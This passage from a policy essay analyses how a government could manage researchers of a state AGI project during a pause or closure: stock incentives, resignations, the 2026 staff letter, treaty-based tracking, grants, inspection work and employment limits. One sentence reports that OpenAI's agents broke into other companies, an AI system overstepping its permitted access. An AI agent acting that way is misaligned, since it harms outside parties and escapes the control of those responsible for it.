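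Shares have become a much bigger part of the pay in these jobs since then. In late 2024, OpenAI let each eligible current employee sell up to $10 million of stock (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025, current and former staff were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*).

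Staff on a government salary would not be paid in company stock. Suppose a new law limits frontier training and halves the price of AI shares. A company researcher who holds $4 million of stock loses $2 million that day, even if she keeps her job and never trains anything dangerous. A state researcher on $180,000 loses nothing until his project closes. Judging by this difference alone, he should be easier to win over to restraint.

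A researcher on the state project may also have a financial interest in the companies. If he came from a company, he may still own its shares. If he expects to return to one, he has an interest in its future value, although a smaller and less certain one than a company researcher has. A law that restrained the companies but spared the state project would suit him well, so his support for it would be little evidence of how he would react to the closure of his own project.

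### Why staff departures make a pause expensive

Within about six months of the OpenAI crisis, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, applied the lesson of the crisis to safety. If a laboratory keeps a promise to stop training more capable models at some danger point, the people most affected are those who do the training. They tend to have high status and old friends throughout the company, so they can rally others against the decision. They can also take their skills and inside knowledge to a competitor that hasn't paused.

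A laboratory that expects researchers to leave if it pauses has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway, it loses researchers to companies that don't, and they may help another company reach the dangerous range sooner, which would reduce the benefit of the pause.

The post recommends making a pause easier on staff. Managers could give early notice, perhaps by running an internal betting market on the chance of a pause, and keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other work. They could offer unhappy staff paid leave, possibly for several years, and build a culture of admiring colleagues who make small sacrifices for safety. Companies could also promise one another to pause together, which would leave staff with fewer places to go. Commenters suggested paying people in money that would keep its value during a pause, or buying back the shares they already held. They also suggested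 assigning each employee a "pause role" in advance, a safety project to join if training stopped.

Another commenter doubted that any of this would be enough. They argued that a paused laboratory would spend its savings keeping experts idle while tens of thousands of newcomers learned the same skills elsewhere, and that AI itself might eventually replace the missing talent. They also pointed out that tens of thousands of people had worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, despite knowing the danger to their own country. The warning is fair, particularly for state projects, since many of those workers presumably thought they were preventing a war.

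The post assumes that laboratories had almost no plans for a pause. A reader objected that Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so it could afford one. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The stated difficulty was competition, and a company that pauses can fall behind by losing staff to competitors.

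### The employees who asked for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to work with other countries on technical tools and institutions that could slow such research if necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into other companies.

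There were 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved that evening (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The total was 1,224 a day later and 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted that it had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

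By the first evening, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a breakdown reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, which may count people who have left or never worked there, so the real shares could be higher. The reported shares were still far below the 97 per cent who had backed Altman.

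In their 2023 letter, the staff made a demand of their own employer and threatened to leave if it refused. The signatories of the 2026 letter asked for something very different and made no threats, which in Hirschman's terms is voice without the threat of exit. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. One of thezvi's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, and that this one would probably not change government policy.

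The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not all agree, though. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy was against stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger and should have mentioned an option to stop. Thezvi agreed with him about the danger but thought far fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop".

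This is evidence against the assumption that AI staff will oppose every limit on their work. Anthropic's employees get most of their pay in stock, and they signed at the highest rate a few months before the company's planned stock listing. But a request for tools that someone might use later costs a shareholder very little. A proposal to close their own laboratory next month would be a better test.

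The statement also explains why someone might support restraint in general but oppose it at her own workplace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better if they cooperated, but each fear being the only one to do so. A state researcher could reason the same way. She might accept a slowdown that applied to everyone but still fight a government that closed her project while the companies kept going.

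### Could staff strike for restraint?

In May 2026, two months before the statement, a proposal for a pledge involving much greater sacrifice appeared online. Researchers at the leading American and Chinese laboratories would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months, but only if enough of their peers did the same. A website would show how many had signed at each laboratory without naming the laboratory. The condition matters because a researcher who stopped alone would give up her salary without slowing the work, but a thousand stopping together might slow it. The proposal was based on a moratorium by synthetic biologists, who had agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

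The proposal listed several barriers to taking part. Participants might lose their jobs, and some had too little saved to go without pay. Foreigners on work visas might have to leave the country, and Chinese researchers might face worse than unemployment. Others might refuse because they thought a stoppage would change nothing, and the organisers had no safe way to check that a person worked at a laboratory. A reader estimated that the laboratories least likely to take part were only two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would fail unless their staff joined it.

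A good outside offer would lower several of these barriers, so private demand could make staff more willing to push for restraint as well as to resist it. But if the only comparable job is at another frontier laboratory, a researcher dismissed for striking would end up advancing the research she went on strike to prevent. To avoid that, she would need a post in applied AI, at a university or at a safety institute.

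### Who leaves first?

Many worried researchers have resigned. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, said AI laboratories were taking a risky gamble with humanity, and Fortune (2025) described his departure as part of an exodus of safety staff. Sutskever left in May 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling very powerful AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the dangers, and that the company's lobbyists were gaining influence.

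Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which deprives those who remain of their best critics. Differences in how often people leave can add up. Suppose a project has 300 core researchers, of whom 60 are seriously worried about safety. If a third of the worried researchers and 5 per cent of the others leave each year, about 18 worried researchers and 206 others remain after three years. The worried share has fallen from 20 per cent to 8 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

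Those who leave can still speak out, but not always freely. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). That May, the public had learned that OpenAI's exit papers included a threat that departing staff would lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Secrecy law would restrict a state project's former staff more, since they could go to prison for breaking it.

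It is uncertain how far this process goes, because no one seems to have compared the views of those who left and those who stayed. OpenAI still had worried people after the exodus. Its chief scientist and its head of safety both signed the 2026 statement, and in September Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a fierce debate inside the company about how fast it could safely go. Some who were relaxed in 2024 may have become alarmed as the models improved. Some who left may have moved to a company they thought more careful. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, where the share of employees who signed was about three times as high. If there were a single state project, its staff could not move to a more careful competitor inside government.

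The selection could also run the other way. The LessWrong post describes eager researchers who leave because their laboratory has stopped, whereas the researchers who resigned from OpenAI were cautious and left because it hadn't. So a project would tend to lose staff who want restraint while it is racing, and staff who don't once it pauses. If a government raced for five years and then suddenly announced a closure, the remaining staff would tend to be those most committed to the work. If it first slowed the work for a year, many of them might leave voluntarily, most probably for private laboratories, and fewer would remain to fight the closure.

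## What could a government offer or require of departing staff?

Article IX of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets out how countries would keep track of AI researchers after a worldwide halt. Each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with people working close to the banned areas, told them what was prohibited and punished violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which a researcher could use if, for example, her new way of reading hospital scans turned out to speed up general-purpose AI.

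American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research before the halt, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government watching. Inspectors could monitor where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as a former AI laboratory that said it now made only products. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compared these auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. The draft leaves the penalties to each country but says they may need to be severe. A footnote suggests that deliberately trying to build superintelligence might become a crime against humanity.

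The plan depends on having few people to watch. Of the roughly 5,000 technical researchers at the leading companies, perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the agency's workload would depend on which researchers it chose to monitor. Scher himself called verifying a research ban a "question mark". He also warned that the problem would change greatly once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to check what those systems were working on.

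Interviews could also spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to restrict. A Chinese official who asked a former project researcher about her past and current work might learn something useful or find a promising recruit. An observer from her own government could stop improper questions but might not notice when one of her answers revealed too much.

### Could governments abuse the tracking?

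Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people could control it. They suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. A separate article would protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and visa cancellation, and void any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation.

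The reply has some force if the treaty prevents superintelligence. It has almost none if a government closes only its own project and companies carry on, because a few people could still end up controlling the technology and the state would be tracking researchers as well. Interviewers and auditors would also have little to look for, since frontier research would be legal. Requiring departing staff to report their next employer might still be worthwhile, because the government would then see if a single company was hiring the whole core team.

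The table compares Article IX with four other measures. The costs rest on assumed salaries, and the other entries are judgements.

| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Cost | Likely side effects | Useful if private frontier laboratories stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, job monitoring and auditors | Secret or foreign research | Low per person | Abuse by governments, leaks to interviewers | Only a duty to report new jobs |
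| Grants like the ISTC's | Foreign recruitment after a halt | $300 million to $3 billion for 1,000 people over three years | Pays many people who would have stayed anyway | Mainly for staff whom companies don't want |
| Transfer to safety, inspection or applied work | Resistance to a halt, foreign recruitment | Salaries plus computing time | Keeps sensitive skills in practice | Partly |
| Paid leave between jobs | Secrets moving to companies | $90 million for 300 people over six months | Delays useful work, deters some recruits | Yes |
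| Limits on work for foreign governments | Foreign recruitment | Low | Falls hardest on foreign-born staff | Yes |

### What would an ISTC for AI researchers cost?

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for monitoring experts' employment and for offering them incentives alongside penalties. It is a weaker precedent for monitoring than for incentives, because its funders knew little about what the scientists did outside its projects.

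Supporting 1,000 former staff for three years would cost a government $300 million at $100,000 a year each, or $3 billion at $1 million a year each, excluding administration. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that under a sister programme of the ISTC, 97 per cent of the money spent on projects in Libya had gone to management and oversight at the US Energy Department's own laboratories, although the legal limit was 35 per cent. If administration took 35 per cent of the AI scheme's total budget, the cheaper version would cost about $460 million.

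By the end of 2017 the ISTC had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, or about $7,500 each. The AI scheme would pay 40 times as much per person at the lower salary and 400 times as much at the higher one. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because many of the ISTC's scientists worked on its projects for only part of the year and a dollar bought much more in Russia. Around 2000, the centre's daily rate for senior scientists was about five times the average Russian wage. Five times the average American wage of roughly $70,000 would be $350,000 a year, or just over $1 billion for 1,000 people over three years. Many senior researchers could still earn more at a frontier company.

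A rich government could afford any of these sums, but most of the money would probably go to people who were never going to work for a hostile state. If 20 of the 1,000 would otherwise have done so, and the payments stopped them all, the government would spend $15 million for each person it stopped at the lower salary and $150 million at the higher one. It couldn't pay only those 20, because it wouldn't know who they were. Whether $15 million is good value depends on how much a rival could gain from one of them. The higher figure is harder to justify unless the higher salary keeps many more people at home.

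The cost could also grow if a treaty halted frontier research everywhere, because company researchers would lose their jobs too. Supporting all 5,000 would cost between $500 million and $5 billion a year. The halt might last for decades, and the support might have to last as long. Even the ISTC's grants continued for more than 20 years.

The ISTC could also support scientists in laboratories that already existed. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, visited 13 ISTC-supported institutes and met about 100 scientists. They were earning enough to stay in their old workplaces and do civilian research, and the committee thought this made them less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States. Soviet physicists who stayed could keep their colleagues and much of their equipment, whereas an AI researcher whose project had closed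 might get a generous grant but have no large computer to use.

If private frontier laboratories stayed open, few of the staff they might hire would want the grants. Most applicants would be compliance officers, managers and technicians at a remote site, who probably need ordinary redundancy pay, retraining and help with moving house more than a science centre.

### Is money what they lack?

Scher and colleagues mention another precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. But those engineers were also allowed to keep building rockets. A halt would forbid AI researchers from continuing their equivalent work, however much the government paid them.

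A government could at least let departing staff train smaller models. The team calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, under favourable assumptions. Renting that much computing at an assumed $3 an hour per chip would cost about $840,000. The two salaries in the ISTC example differ by $900,000 a year, so a government that paid the lower one could use the savings to give every researcher one training run of the largest permitted size each year. The closed project's data centre might provide the computing for less.

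Many researchers would probably prefer $100,000 and a serious training run to $1 million and nothing to do. Los Alamos kept some of its scientists in 1946 partly because the work was interesting, although other employers paid better. But no one has asked AI researchers to make this choice. The largest permitted run would also be only about a fifth the size of the one that produced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in 2025, so it would not satisfy a researcher who cared only about being at the frontier.

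Computing time would be a weak offer if companies were still racing to build AGI. They could give a researcher a part in a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the government would have to keep much of its project going to compete.

### Finding them other work

Inspecting other countries' data centres would give some former staff worthwhile work. The draft requires continuous checks at every large group of AI chips. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one, and might rerun part of a declared job to confirm that the operator had described it honestly. Someone who had trained frontier models would be unusually good at spotting a false description. Inspectors can't rely on remote monitoring yet because existing chips are too easy to tamper with. Scher and colleagues think a secure version might take two to five years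 to develop, and this work could employ chip designers and security engineers who had lost their jobs because of the treaty.

It is less clear how many people these inspection jobs would employ. Two resident inspectors at each of 200 monitored sites would mean 400 posts, many of which would suit a good data-centre technician better than a senior researcher. Inspectors would also keep their knowledge of restricted methods current and might learn other countries' methods. After ten years, a disgruntled inspector could therefore be more useful to a secret project than when she started.

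The government would need to screen any applied research it permitted. According to GAO, American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year for the ISTC and its sister centre in Ukraine. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. AI proposals would raise this problem more often, in safety research as well as applied work, and a committee that rejected every doubtful one would leave former staff with little to do.

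If private laboratories were still open, transfers to safety or inspection work would mainly keep staff who preferred that work to building stronger models. The transfers could still be valuable, because a researcher who had left the project out of fear of the AI race would have somewhere to work besides another competitor in it. But the government would probably lose the more ambitious model-builders, and it would have to pay the others enough to live near the companies trying to hire them.

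### Paying people to wait

Paid leave between jobs gives secrets time to go out of date. If companies keep cutting the computation they need by a factor of three each year, a secret method that halves it today would save them only about 13 per cent after six months. Knowledge of failed experiments might stay useful for longer, and an engineer's skills would hardly fade in that time.

A government could keep 300 core researchers on paid leave for six months for $90 million, if each earned $600,000 a year. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had done something similar, keeping some departing British staff out of rival laboratories for up to a year on full pay. In California, which voids most non-compete agreements, a government would probably have to pass a federal law or keep people formally employed until the leave ended. The leave would also give staff on work visas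 more time to find a sponsor, if immigration officials counted it as employment.

Paid leave works best when frontier companies are still hiring and improving quickly. Under a halt, secret methods would go out of date slowly, so the leave would provide little more than temporary income.

### The limits on former intelligence staff

The United States already restricts where some former officials may work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people who held the most sensitive intelligence posts may never do security-related work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. They must wait 30 months before doing such work for any other foreign government. The rules also cover contractors, and they extend to work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely funds. Anyone who takes such a job must report it when they accept it and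 every year after that, with no end date. Breaking the rules can bring up to five years in prison.

In 2022, Congress tightened the law on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments. Previously, they only had to report such jobs for up to two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Under the old rule, a former NSA hacker could have gone straight to Project Raven, the Emirati government's hacking unit. A hacker leaving a covered post would now have to wait two and a half years. The officials who wrote the new rules worried about foreign governments gaining "experience and expertise", according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, so the restrictions can apply even to someone who never reveals a secret.

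Enforcement depends heavily on self-reporting, and no prosecution under the law seems to have become public. A prison sentence is also a weak threat to someone who has settled in Beijing. The law should work best on people who want to keep living and working in the United States. Private demand for AI researchers would help, since someone with several good offers at home gives up little by refusing a foreign government.

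The law would need changes to cover a state AGI project well. The president can designate other government bodies as part of the intelligence community, according to *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That might bring the project's staff under the existing rules. But they could still join a privately funded Chinese company to work on a commercial chatbot, because the rules cover only security-related work for a government or for a company it controls or largely funds. To close that gap, Congress would have to restrict certain kinds of work, such as training models above a certain size, regardless of who owned the company.

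It would also need a quick way to grant exceptions. The directive gave officials a target of 60 days to make a recommendation on each request and another 60 to decide, with no appeal. An employer might not wait four months. Congress relaxed the test in December 2024, and an agency head can now allow a job that would not harm national security.

### Would strict terms drive good people away?

Strict terms may keep good people from joining the project. Suppose a researcher will work on it for three years at $180,000 a year and expects to earn $600,000 a year at a company afterwards. If her contract bars her from working at frontier companies for a year after she leaves, without pay, and she has no other income that year, she loses $600,000. That is $200,000 for every year on the project, more than her salary. Most people with her prospects would refuse, and the project would have to hire people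 with worse prospects.

If the government paid her $600,000 during that year, the bar would cost her little money, but she would still lose a year in a fast-moving field, which may matter a good deal. Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft executive who used to work at DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-compete terms. He may have been biased, since he had an interest in hiring them.

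A ban on working for the Chinese government would deter far fewer recruits, because most Americans don't plan to work for it. It would matter more to a researcher with parents in Shanghai. Excluding foreign-born staff too broadly can itself push them towards a rival. Strict limits on jobs in America could also drive people abroad. If a former employee had to wait a year before joining an American frontier company but could start at a laboratory in Abu Dhabi immediately, the rule would make the foreign job more attractive.

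In his talk, Scher responded to the argument that AI researchers should have freedom of movement by pointing out that the United States already tries hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting. But people who take sensitive intelligence posts now learn about the restrictions beforehand and sign an agreement to report later foreign work. When Congress introduced the permanent ban, it exempted people who had already left covered posts and gave current staff between 30 and 60 days to leave and avoid the ban.

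A government that waited until the project closed to announce its terms would be in a much weaker position. It would have no job left to offer in return for a signature, and staff would already have made plans. It could pay them to sign, but a severance payment of $100,000 would appeal mostly to people with poor job prospects. Those with offers of $1 million would decline, and they are the people whose movements would matter most. Imposing the terms by law would avoid that problem, but it might lead to lawsuits and would give loyal staff a grievance just as foreign recruiters began contacting them.

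Terms agreed at hiring have a weakness too, because the government may not keep them. A researcher who joins in 2028 and is promised a year's paid leave when she departs will need Congress to provide the money at that point. If the project closes because Congress has stopped funding it, her leave may be one of the first things cut. The government could put the money in a trust when it hires her, which would make the promise easier to believe but increase the project's cost from the start.

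If the government took over a private laboratory, its researchers could find their existing jobs subject to lifelong restrictions they had no real choice about. They would need time to leave before the new terms applied, as intelligence staff had, and some of the best would probably go.
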